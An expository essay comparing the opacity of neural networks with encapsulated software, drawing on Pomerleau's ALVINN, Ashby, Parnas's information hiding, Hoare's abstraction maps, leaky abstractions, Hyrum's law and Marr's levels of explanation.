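# Neural networks as black boxes: how far the comparison with encapsulated software holds

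## What do people mean when they call a system a black box?

A black box is a system that people deal with only through its inputs and outputs. Engineers first used the term for electrical circuits. It was later applied to minds, markets and software, and is now used most often about artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers adjusted by a training procedure. In software engineering, a black box is usually an achievement, because a programmer has deliberately hidden a component's workings so that nobody else has to think about them. People in machine learning usually use the term to complain that nobody can say why a system does what it does, even when they can see all of its numbers. It is not obvious how much the two uses have in common beyond the name.

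### A network that steered by the grass

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. He kept improving it, and by the early 1990s he would drive for a few minutes while the network trained on the images and his steering, then let it take over. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau describes a run on a four-lane divided highway after the network had trained on a two-mile stretch of it. The network drove for about four miles, until the vehicle reached a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene.

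The cause was the grass that bordered the left side of the road all along the training stretch. In the coarse camera image, it formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle drifted, the larger the triangle grew, and the more a good driver would steer to the right. The triangle was therefore an excellent guide to the correct steering, and the trained network depended heavily on it, but the bridge had no grass to form one.

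Accounts differ on how Pomerleau found this out. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) credits extensive testing of the network's responses to visual stimuli. In Pomerleau's thesis, examining the inside of the network plays a larger part. He tested the network on 180 recorded highway images, and the steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail on the left. This told him when the network failed. To find out why, he looked at a diagram of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each pixel pushes each internal unit up or down. He drew them as grids of light and dark squares, laid out like the camera image, and found large weights in the upper corners and little in the centre and at the bottom, where the road was.

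Pomerleau had met a similar fault before. His earlier paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a network that he trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Analysis of its internal units showed that it had only weak detectors for the road itself and steered mostly by the ditch, which was on the left when it drove the other way.

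So Pomerleau had some grounds for one of the thesis's central claims, that neural networks "are not just black boxes". But his case was favourable, as he partly acknowledged. His highway network had only four internal units, and its weights could be laid out as a picture because the task was spatial. He still called some weights in one diagram "puzzling" and thought that inspection by eye could explain only roughly what a unit does. When he trained a network on a road without left turns, its weight diagram showed little sign that anything was wrong. He exposed the fault by varying the position and angle of the road in the input images and recording the activity of the output unit for the correct direction. The full form of this method, which he called sensitivity analysis, combines the two approaches by tracking what each internal unit contributes as the input changes.

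### Withheld, encapsulated, unexplained

Pomerleau had written ALVINN and could print every weight, so nothing was hidden from him, but for a while he still did not know why the vehicle swerved. People use "black box" for his situation and for at least two others that have little in common with it.

A system is *withheld* when someone has the internals and does not show them to others. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* describes the usual commercial case, in which developers hide a trained model or its training data to protect their intellectual property. A system is *encapsulated* when its designers have hidden the internals behind an interface (the set of operations through which others may use it) so that users need not know them. A system is *unexplained* when nobody can say how the internals produce the behaviour, whether or not others can inspect them.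 According to the same article, researchers sometimes apply "black box" even to a "glass box", a system whose algorithm, training data and model are all public, because they do not fully understand how it works.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A company may withhold the code of its proprietary sorting routine, but the programmers who wrote it can explain every step. The sort function in an open-source library is only encapsulated, since anyone can read its code but few people need to. An open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, is not withheld, but even its developer can't explain most of what it does with those weights. A model that customers can reach only through a paid service is both withheld and unexplained, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.

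*Opacity* is a given person or group's lack of understanding of a system, so it also depends on who is looking. It can have any of these causes or none of them. The open-source sort function is opaque to someone who cannot read code, but they could come to understand it by learning to program. The proprietary routine is opaque to its buyers but not to its authors, and perhaps not to outsiders either, since hackers can often reconstruct hidden software by watching how it behaves. An unexplained system is opaque to everyone, including its authors.

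### The term before neural networks

The encyclopedia article *Black box* traces the idea to electronic circuit theory, where engineers found they could characterise a circuit by its response to signals at its terminals, without regard to the parts inside. One historian of the field credits Franz Breisig with explicitly treating circuits this way in 1921. Wilhelm Cauer published the most developed form of the approach in 1941, without using the term, and the modern sense seems to have entered English around 1945. Something like the withheld sense also existed early on, since according to the essay *All Boxes Are Black*, makers built devices that would do a job without revealing their components to military or commercial rivals.

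Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, turned the engineers' habit into a theory. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagined an experimenter who faces a box with controls and dials and knows nothing else about it. The experimenter tries different inputs and records the states of the input and output moment by moment, in what Ashby called the protocol. In his example, the input can be α or β and the output f, g, h or j, and some regularities emerge after seventeen entries. For example, whenever the input is α and the output is j, the next output is f. The experimenter can collect such regularities into a table of what follows what. Ashby concluded that everything the experimenter can learn about the box this way is a rearrangement of the protocol.

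Two limits follow. The first is that the protocol may have gaps. In Ashby's example, the output g occurs only once, at the start, under input α. The experimenter cannot bring it back, and so cannot find out what g would have led to under β. Similarly, a record of four good miles of highway with no bridge doesn't show what the vehicle will do on a bridge. The second limit is that even a complete record would not reveal the mechanism, because, as Ashby wrote, "the behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely". His example was a circuit that should conduct only when two relays are both switched on, which can be built with two contacts in a row or with an indefinitely large number of other arrangements. Two driving networks could likewise steer identically on every grassy mile, one by the lane markings and the other by the grass, and then differ on a bridge, where there is no grass.

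Ranulph Glanville, a later philosopher and engineer in the same tradition, extended the idea. *All Boxes Are Black* reports his view that a black box is a convenient abstraction marking the boundary between an observer and what the observer does not know, and that any success in opening one holds for that observer and perhaps only for a time. This view is useful because it treats opacity as a relation between a system and an observer. But it is too broad as a definition, because if every box is black, the term no longer distinguishes a sorting routine from ALVINN.

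Complaints about unexplained software did not begin with neural networks. An essay in Eurozine traces them back several decades. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might come to understand what a machine was doing only long after it had acted. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher, argued in 1967 that the strict grammar of a programming language does not give programmers a precise idea of what their program will do. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs", large systems that teams had built over many years and whose original authors had mostly left. One of his later examples, a simulation of the world economy called Globus, had only about ten thousand lines of code.

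The term itself was in use by 1987. In *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum* and his colleague Klaus Haefner, the interviewer said that programmers often could not follow the complicated operations of their own programs and made do with a "black box" model, asking only which results came out for which inputs. Haefner agreed that people kept building systems too complicated to understand, and he thought this was dangerous. They were discussing ordinary programs, and "black box" meant that the programs' workings were unexplained.

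Neural networks differ from the programs that worried Weizenbaum. Those programs had become incomprehensible through their size and history, but somebody had written each line for a reason, and a patient reader could hope to recover it. The weights of a neural network have no such reasons to recover, because a training algorithm sets them.

### How a network computes, and where its numbers come from

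A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, carried out by units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, which for ALVINN was an image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*, which is passed to the following layer. Activations vary from image to image, but the weights stay the same once training is over. ALVINN's last layer had 30 units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle steered towards the peak of activity among them. One complete calculation from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

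In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 weights in a network with four units in the middle layer. The total is 961 × 4 plus 5 × 30, which includes one extra, constant input to each layer. Current language models have billions of weights, but a much smaller network is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that a network has two inputs, the size of the grass patch (1.0) and the offset of the lane line (0.5). It has two middle units and one output, where a positive number means a turn to the right. The rule for the middle units is that a negative sum becomes zero. With some arbitrary starting weights, the forward pass goes as follows:

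- First middle unit: 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.0
- Second middle unit: −1.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0
- Output: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8

The human driver, at that moment, steered 0.5. The output is 0.3 too high, and the squared error is 0.09.

Training reduces this error by *gradient descent*. For each weight, it calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would change if that weight alone increased slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Back-propagation, the method Pomerleau used, finds all these slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. The output weight of 0.8 has a slope of 2 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.6, so with a step size of 0.1 it falls to 0.74. The weight on the grass has a slope of 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.48, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.452. The same calculation lowers the weight on the lane line from 1.0 to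 0.976. The second middle unit was at zero, so none of its weights change. A new forward pass gives about 0.70, closer to the driver's 0.5.

Training a network takes many such steps. ALVINN's training took about five minutes, in roughly fifty rounds over a changing set of 200 images. Nothing in the arithmetic identifies grass as a poor guide for steering. An input that consistently correlates with the driver's steering helps lower the error, and its weights will tend to reflect that.

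People write the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. Pomerleau chose the size of the image, the number of units, the meaning of the outputs and the stretch of road, but no line of his program told the network to steer by the grass. To remove that habit, he changed the training images and observed the result, rather than editing the weights. Pomerleau reports that he first added random speckle to every image and was surprised when the steering got worse, because the speckle blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the clearest thing in view. He then altered or added whole patches, mostly towards the upper corners, in three out of every four presentations. After this training, the weights in the corners were small and the network relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. It drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, over the bridge and beyond.

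How people should treat a trained network depends on which sense of "black box" fits it. If the network is encapsulated, its users may ignore the insides, as they do with a sort function, provided that they have a specification stating what it guarantees for every permitted input. Nobody could have written a specification for the highway network that would have covered the bridge. If the network is merely withheld, publishing the weights should settle the matter. If it is unexplained, someone still has to work out what the published weights do. A person who picks the wrong sense may trust a guarantee that nobody gave, or ask for disclosure and receive several billion numbers with no explanation of what they do.

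## What does software encapsulation hide, and what does it promise in return?

Programmers can ignore the inside of a sort function because somebody has told them exactly what it does. Under encapsulation, the users of a module give up any say in how it works, and in return its authors guarantee what it does, even if they later rewrite it completely. The computer scientist David Parnas worked out the principle around 1970, after watching a project suffer for the lack of it.

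The project was at Philips in the Netherlands, where Parnas spent a year's leave from his academic post. Parnas recalls in *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (2002) that a colleague named Jan was building a compiler and had to generate the machine instructions for "opening" a file. Over lunch, Jan asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file meant. Johan drew the control block, the table that the database system used to open files, on a napkin and marked where each address and control bit went. The napkin went into a binder, and others on the compiler team copied it. Later the format of the control block changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the compiler and the database system did not work when the teams put them together.

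Parnas felt at the time that the drawing was a mistake, but he could not say what the two men should have done instead, because Jan did need some information. After returning to teaching, Parnas concluded that they should have shared a description of what the operation does and left the layout of the table to a single module.

### One program divided in two ways

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, made the case with a small program that produces a keyword-in-context index. The program reads lines of text, such as titles, and forms the "circular shifts" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. The title "Trees grow slowly" yields "grow slowly Trees", "slowly Trees grow" and "Trees grow slowly", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

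Programmers usually divide such a program by drawing a flowchart and making each step a module. An input module reads the lines into memory, packs four characters into each machine word (a fixed-size unit of memory) and keeps a table of where each line starts. A second module builds a table of where each shift begins, a third puts that table into alphabetical order, and a fourth prints the result. A master control module runs them in sequence. All the programmers have to know the layout of the tables, because their modules communicate through them.

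Parnas's alternative starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and assigns each one to a module that hides it from the others. A line storage module holds the text and offers functions for accessing it. CHAR(r,w,c) returns character c of word w in line r without revealing how the characters are stored in memory. The circular shifter offers similar functions, as if there were a second, longer text made up of all the shifts. The programmer may store that text, store only an index to it, or have the module compute each character on request. The alphabetizer offers a function ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order.

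Parnas then went through five decisions that the programmers might want to revise, and asked which modules they would have to rewrite.

| Decision that changes | Flowchart division | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | Every module | Line storage |
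| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Putting the whole list in order once, in advance | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

The last row shows that encapsulation can hide even the timing of work. Under the flowchart division, the output module works only if the alphabetical index is complete before that module starts. In the other version, a caller of ITH cannot find out when the sorting happened, so the programmer writing the alphabetizer can spread the sorting out over time.

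Parnas's criterion, which he called *information hiding*, is to keep a design decision inside one module so that the others cannot depend on it. McConnell (1996), in *Missing in Action*, traces the "black boxes" of later program design methods to this idea and gives a smaller example. If every new object in a program needs a unique number, programmers can write "add one to the highest number so far" in hundreds of places, or they can write it once in a function called NewID() and call that function each time. If they later decide to reuse the numbers of deleted objects, programmers who used NewID() have only that function to edit.

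Parnas noted that both divisions of the index program could lead to identical machine code. Someone who had only that code could not tell which division the programmers had used. He recommended merging the small routines for speed, even though the separation between modules might then no longer be clear in the final code. The boundary between modules lies in the source text, the documents and the division of labour, which people need to understand and change the program.

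The evidence in the 1972 article is slight. The index program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas called his claim that the second version is easier to understand a subjective judgment. He had also run a better test, in a class project with five modules. For each module, four students each wrote a version using a different method, which gave 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. Parnas picked 25 combinations at random, under 3 per cent of the total, and all of them "eventually" ran, though some may have needed repairs first. But the students did not know which combinations he would try, so they could not tailor their modules to particular versions of the others.

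### Hiding a detail is different from neglecting it

All abstraction leaves out details, and Colburn and Shute (2007), in *Abstraction in Computer Science*, distinguish two ways of doing so. In *information neglect*, people leave out details that do not matter to the question. A geometer who proves a theorem about right triangles ignores their colour, and nobody else has to attend to it. In *information hiding*, the details remain essential at a lower level. A programmer who calls NewID() can ignore the counter behind it, but the program fails if no one has written that counter.

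Their larger example is the Internet, which engineers have built in layers. The program at the top passes down a message. The transport layer breaks the message into blocks and reassembles them at the other end, the network layer chooses a route for each block, and the physical layer turns bits into electrical signals, light or radio waves. The programmers of each layer rely on the one beneath without access to how it works. Engineers have replaced much of the physical layer with faster technology without needing to change the programs above it.

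The distinction works better for individual omissions than for whole disciplines. Colburn and Shute draw it between mathematics and computer science, but they partly admit that this is too simple when they grant that the theory of computation abstracts in the mathematical way. An omitted detail is hidden if somebody still has to get it right, and anyone who calls it hidden should be able to name the level at which it matters and the people who take care of it there.

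### The contract of a sorting routine

A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* states what the caller must supply, and the *postcondition* states what the module guarantees in return. For a routine that sorts whole numbers, they might read:

- Precondition: the input is a finite list of whole numbers.
- Postcondition: the output contains the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before, and no number is larger than the one after it.

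The postcondition must require both that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, because a routine that always returned an empty list would meet the first requirement, and one that returned its input unchanged would meet the second. Parnas's 1971 report, which has the same title as his article, gives a formal specification of the alphabetizer with two similar requirements. Every line must appear somewhere in the index, and each line must be in alphabetical order with its neighbour. Since there are exactly as many places as lines, no line can appear twice. The report also specifies what happens when callers break the rules. If a caller asks for line 0, for instance, the module calls an error routine, which the caller has to provide.

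Insertion sort and merge sort both meet the sorting contract. Given the list [4, 1, 3, 2], insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already handled, producing [4], [1, 4], [1, 3, 4] and finally [1, 2, 3, 4]. Merge sort splits the list into [4, 1] and [3, 2], sorts each half to get [1, 4] and [2, 3], and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The steps have little in common, but the results agree on every list of whole numbers because the postcondition allows only one answer for each list.

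A programmer can show that insertion sort satisfies the contract without trying it on any lists. A single number is already in order. If the numbers handled so far are in order, inserting the next one after everything no larger and before everything larger keeps them in order. The argument covers even lists that nobody has sorted. Ashby's experimenter, who could only record the inputs and outputs of a sealed box, could not reach such a conclusion.

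A caller could still tell the two routines apart by timing them, because the contract doesn't specify speed. On a million numbers in the worst order, insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort at most about 20 million. If the routine sorted customer records by city, the contract also wouldn't specify the order of two customers in the same city. That order may depend on a detail as small as which half a merge takes from first when there is a tie.

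### Four marks of encapsulation

The index and the sorting routine have four features in common, and together they separate encapsulation from mere concealment.

1. *A specification written first.* Someone states what the module guarantees for every permitted input, independently of any particular code, so there is a standard by which the code can be wrong.
2. *Substitutability.* Any implementation that meets the specification can take the place of any other, and callers who rely only on the specification still get everything it guarantees.
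3. *Changes that stay local.* When the authors revise a hidden decision, they edit the module that hides it and leave the rest alone.
4. *An inside that someone can open and explain.* A person with access can show how the code meets the specification, or find the part at fault when it does not.

An interface alone supplies none of these, because a company can put a sealed program or a trained network behind a set of operations without writing down what it guarantees.

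The specification must also avoid guaranteeing too much. Parnas called it a design error that he had specified the order of the shifts in his own circular shifter. The rest of the program needed to know only that every shift was there, that none appeared twice, and which line each came from. Specifying the order ruled out an implementation that produces the shifts in alphabetical order from the start and leaves the alphabetizer with nothing to do. One way to avoid such errors is to describe operations only by their effects on each other. Guttag, Horowitz and Musser, in *Abstract Data Types and Software Validation*, recommend algebraic axioms for this purpose. For a stack, a pile from which a program can take only the top item, one such axiom would be that adding an item and then removing the top one restores the original stack, however the stack is stored in memory.

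A withheld library can also have the fourth mark, which does not require that everybody can look inside. In large systems, though, even the programmers with access need help finding the right place. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss proposed a "module guide", a hierarchical document that leads designers and maintainers to the part they need.

### The condition in symbols

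Hoare (1972), in *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations*, gave programmers a way to prove that hidden code does what the interface promises. It uses two descriptions of the same system. The *concrete* states are the ones that the code manipulates, and the *abstract* states are the ones that users think about. An *abstraction map* a takes each concrete state x to the abstract state it stands for. Let f be an operation in the code, and F the operation that users believe they are performing. The code is correct if

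a(f(x)) = F(a(x)) for every permitted x.

Running the code and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the input first and then performing the abstract operation. Mathematicians say the two routes commute.

Suppose that users want a set of numbers, in which order and repetition mean nothing, and the programmer stores it as a list. The map a then forgets order and repetition. It is many-to-one, since the lists [1, 3], [3, 1] and [3, 1, 3] all stand for the set {1, 3}. Let F add 5 to the set, and let f put 5 at the front of the list:

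- Code first: f([3, 1, 3]) = [5, 3, 1, 3], which stands for {1, 3, 5}.
- Translation first: [3, 1, 3] stands for {1, 3}, and adding 5 gives {1, 3, 5}.

The routes agree for this list and for every other. Suppose the programmer then writes a second operation, meant to remove 3 from the set, that deletes the first 3 in the list. This works on [3, 1], but on [3, 1, 3] it leaves [1, 3], which stands for {1, 3} instead of {1}. A tester who used only lists without repeats would never see the fault, which is why the condition has to hold for every permitted x. The programmer can fix the fault by deleting every 3 or by permitting only lists without repeats. With the second fix, the operation that adds a number must check whether the number is already there. The University of Washington's course slides *Correctness of data structures* state the corresponding condition for pushing an item onto a stack,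 with the precondition that the stack is not full.

The condition covers only the program's own operations. It does not establish whether the match would hold if someone altered a state by hand.

The map also helps with an objection Parnas raised in his 2002 essay to the phrase "levels of abstraction". He argued that levels require a relation that has no loops, and that no one who used the phrase had defined "more abstract than". Without a definition, we can't say whether a module that hides how a program represents angles is more abstract than one that hides the details of a printer. Colburn and Shute are open to this objection because they explain levels by the amount of detail hidden and offer no way to measure it. Parnas accepted a different relation, "uses", in which program A uses program B if B must be present when A runs. He warned that even under this relation, the programs within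 one module may belong at different levels.

His complaint counts against a single hierarchy that assigns every part of a system to a level, but not against encapsulation, because an abstraction map relates two particular descriptions, and anyone can check whether it commutes. The complaint does mean that people who call one description of a system "higher-level" than another should be able to produce the map between them.

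### Leaks

Real software often falls short of what encapsulation promises. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky, states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when details that users were supposed to be able to ignore affect them anyway.

Spolsky's main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. It runs on top of IP, which may lose packets of data or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP software checks what arrives, resends missing packets and puts them all in order, so that its users see a reliable connection. But if the cable is cut, nothing arrives, and if the network is overloaded, everything slows down. Databases leak too. The query language SQL lets programmers describe the data they want and leaves the search procedure to the database, yet one query can run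 thousands of times slower than another that is logically equivalent. Spolsky also describes an organisation that kept its users' files on a remote server, including the files that told the mail system where to forward messages. When the server went down, the mail system found no forwarding files, and a few messages disappeared.

Some programmers think the law claims too much. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls it "overly dogmatic" and gives the counterexample of software for arithmetic on very large numbers, which produces the same results whatever multiplication the hardware provides. HackerNoon points out that the law is hard to disprove, since its defenders can dismiss as trivial any abstraction that does not leak, and the qualifier "to some degree" is broad. Both criticisms seem right, but neither refutes Spolsky's examples. He is probably also right that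 abstractions "don't save us time learning", because programmers who rely on one must still learn what lies beneath it to cope when it leaks.

These examples are different kinds of leak, however, and we need a specification to tell them apart. The lost email breaks a promise, because remote files were supposed to behave like local ones. The slow query breaks no promise, because it returns the right results and speed was never specified. TCP falls in between. Spolsky admits that he told "a little fib" when he first wrote that TCP guarantees delivery, and a careful contract would promise delivery only if the connection works. In terms of the abstraction map, the slow query lets the caller distinguish two concrete procedures that have the same abstract description.

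Spolsky can also explain every leak he describes. He knows which file was missing and why, and he tells programmers with a slow query to open the query plan analyser, which shows the steps the database uses to run it. He may have picked cases he understood, but programmers routinely respond to a leak in ordinary software by looking beneath the abstraction, finding the code or component responsible, and changing it or working around it.

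### When users depend on what nobody promised

Even when a module meets its contract, its developers can lose the freedom to change how it works inside. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, it no longer matters what the contract promises, since "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Google's chapter on how its engineers maintain software over decades treats this observation, known as Hyrum's law, as a dominant factor in any change to old code. The law is based on experience, and the chapter doesn't measure how many users are enough.

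The standard example is the hash table, which uses a formula to choose where in memory to store each item, so that a program can find it again quickly. If a program lists the contents, they come out in an order that depends on the formula. The documentation for Java's HashMap states that this order is not guaranteed. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a 2021 blog post by eaftan, reports that the order nevertheless stayed the same for years at a time, and programmers came to rely on it, mostly by accident. Some wrote tests that passed only if the items came out in the current order. At a large company, upgrading Java could break code in thousands of places.

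The callers were at fault, since they had relied on something the contract expressly excluded, but that did not make the upgrade easier. The developers of JUnit, a Java testing tool, responded to the problem by promising their users the old order. The team that eaftan describes instead modified Java so that the order changed each time a program started, and had the broken tests fixed. Nobody could then depend on a particular order, because there was no fixed order to observe. Even so, according to Google's chapter, some code uses the shuffled order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

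In Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, Google engineers describe a similar failure with a hashing function called GoodFastHash. The code included a comment that the formula might change. Other programmers relied on its current behaviour anyway, and some production systems needed it to find stored data. This delayed improvements to the function.

Hyrum's law therefore weakens substitutability and the locality of changes, often badly. But the specification still applies, so engineers can use it to tell whether the implementation or the calling code is at fault, and to choose between guaranteeing more behavior and enforcing the original specification.

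### Code that nobody understands

Legacy systems fit this ideal less well. In 1987, Weizenbaum and Haefner worried about large programs that people could no longer follow, even though the source code was available. Parnas's essay describes one way this happens. He saw firms where nobody had explained the design criteria to the maintenance programmers, who then reversed good decisions because they saw no point in them. Once, when he was explaining the advantages of a certain structure, a listener began to understand and said, "Oh, too bad we changed it." These maintainers could read what the code did but did not know the reasons for it, so they failed to preserve the boundaries between modules.

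Even the index program, the best-known example of information hiding, failed to hide one of its own assumptions. Thirty years later, Parnas reported this flaw, which only one person had ever noticed. He had written every module on the assumption that the text consisted of strings of characters, which made sorting slow because comparing strings takes much longer than comparing numbers. Replacing each word with a number that preserves the alphabetical order would make the program faster, but no one could make that change inside a single module. Parnas also thought that most industrial developers did not apply information hiding at all.

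So being software does not make a system encapsulated. A program whose specification is missing or out of date may be a black box, in the sense of being unexplained, until someone reads it, and reading it can take more work than writing a replacement. But each statement has a fixed meaning in its programming language, and a maintainer who traces a fault to one of them can often recover the decision behind it. At Philips it took some time to find out why the compiler and the database system would not work together, and longer to correct the compiler. Once found, the cause could be stated in one sentence: Jan's team had written code for a table that no longer matched the one on the napkin.

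## Do we understand neural networks because we built them and can read every weight?

The engineers at Philips traced their compiler's failure to an outdated drawing on a napkin. Many researchers think nobody can explain a large neural network in that way, so they call it a black box in the unexplained sense. Others think the label is a mistake. Some of them argue that people designed and built these systems and therefore know how they work, while others point out that anyone who has the weights can read and change every one of them, which people would not expect of a black box. If either argument is right, nothing about networks is unexplained, and people can complain only that some companies do not share theirs.

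### What the builders know

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that people know the mechanistic structure of any artificial neural network, because they designed and built it, and also know what it is for and what mathematical function from inputs to target outputs they want it to approximate. "Mysterianism" is the doctrine that nobody can understand the human mind, and Guest and colleagues think that people who call networks black boxes are applying it to an engineered machine. They describe this as "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They think the problem is the word "understanding", which they say has no technical meaning in these discussions and is used to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

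They also reply to anyone who points to the surprising behaviour of networks that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, sometimes do things that people cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, obeys equations that physicists have known for centuries. Nobody can predict its motion for long, because tiny differences at the start soon grow large, but no physicist would call it a mystery. They seem right that surprising behaviour alone is not evidence that people don't understand a system.

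Guest and colleagues also don't think that size changes anything. Each unit in a network does roughly the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They ask what difference it makes to have hundreds or thousands of units if people understand one. In a passage that a reader quotes on an Italian mailing list, they say the new thing is the amount of data, which has grown from nine thousand data points in 1988 to more or less everything on the internet in 2025.

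Dean Pomerleau had all three kinds of knowledge about ALVINN. He had designed the network himself and wanted it to steer as he did, but he could not tell from any of this why the vehicle swerved at the bridge.

### The level between the task and the arithmetic

The neuroscientist David Marr named what Pomerleau was missing when he distinguished three levels at which people can explain a system that processes information. The *computational level* covers what problem the system solves. The *algorithmic level* covers which representations and steps it uses. The *implementation level* covers what carries out those steps, such as neurons, transistors or, in a network, weights and arithmetic. Marr thought that a description at the lowest level could not replace the other two. *Blueprints of the Mind* quotes a 1982 remark in which he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying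 bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

In June 2026, Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, used Marr's levels to answer Guest and colleagues in his essay *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. He accepts everything on their list but argues that none of it belongs to the algorithmic level, because the purpose and the target function belong to the computational level and the structure that people designed belongs to the implementation level.

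Zakai's example is a traditional chess engine, which people wrote as ordinary code. At the computational level, it chooses moves that should help it win. At the implementation level, it is a program in some language, compiled and running on a processor. Between these levels, it might look up memorised positions, or it might calculate a few moves ahead and score the results, perhaps counting three points for a knight and five for a rook. Only some of these methods can beat the world's best player.

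Suppose someone bets money on beating the engine. It helps to know that the engine looks only three moves ahead, because the player can then prepare a threat that takes four moves to appear. If the engine instead relies entirely on memorised positions, knowing that helps too, because a few odd moves will take the game to a position it has no record of. Knowing only that the engine plays chess doesn't help, and neither does access to the computer. Even a player who had the source code would search it for facts such as how far ahead the engine looks or whether it relies on memorised positions.

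The developers of a chess network choose the arithmetic it performs and supply examples with the right answers. They do not specify whether it should memorise or calculate, or how many moves it should look ahead, so they have to investigate the finished network to find out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." This is true of the algorithm the network learns, although people do build the structure and the training procedure. The argument that we understand neural networks because we built them works only if people built the algorithm too.

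*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a related mistake the "Re-description Fallacy". People make it when they assume that describing a language model as matrix multiplication, or as a predictor of the next word or part of a word, settles a question about its causal mechanisms. The first description is at Marr's lowest level and the second is at his highest, so a person can know both and still not know how the model arrives at its prediction.

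Guest and colleagues know Marr's scheme, but in a passage that Zakai quotes, they hold that laws bridging its levels are impossible in principle, in machines as much as in brains. They link this to Leibniz's argument that nobody who inspects a mechanism will ever find a perception in it. Zakai agrees that nobody will find thoughts or feelings by looking at weights. But a chess engine's search depth is neither a thought nor a feeling, and programmers can determine it.

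The levels themselves are also open to doubt. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls them a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because researchers have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and justify that choice. This should worry anyone who assumes that a network has exactly one algorithm. But it does little to support the argument that we understand networks because we built them, since moving the boundary between two levels doesn't explain a swerve.

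### From one unit to many

The claim that understanding one unit means understanding many is easy to test on a small case. A logistic unit with two inputs computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)),

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. If the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is well above zero, p is close to 1, and if it is well below zero, p is close to 0. There is nothing more to know about a single unit.

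Suppose that the inputs are two switches, each 0 or 1, and that the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. No single logistic unit can do this, because it would have to meet four requirements:

- Both off: b < 0
- Only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive and the last requirement fails.

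Three units, two in the middle and one for the output, can do this in different ways. In network A, one middle unit is active when at least one switch is on (its sum is 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10), and the other when both are on (20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30). The output unit is active when the first middle unit is active and the second is not. In network B, one middle unit is active when only the first switch is on (20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10), and the other when only the second is on (20x₂ − 20x₁ − 10). The output unit is active when either middle unit is. The activations, rounded to whole numbers, are as follows.

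| Switches | Middle units of A | Middle units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks have the same kind of unit, the same layout and the same task, and they give the same output for every permitted input. But they use different algorithms, so their outputs can differ on other inputs. If a faulty sensor reports 2 for the first switch and 1 for the second, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Someone who understood the unit and the task perfectly would still not know which output to expect.

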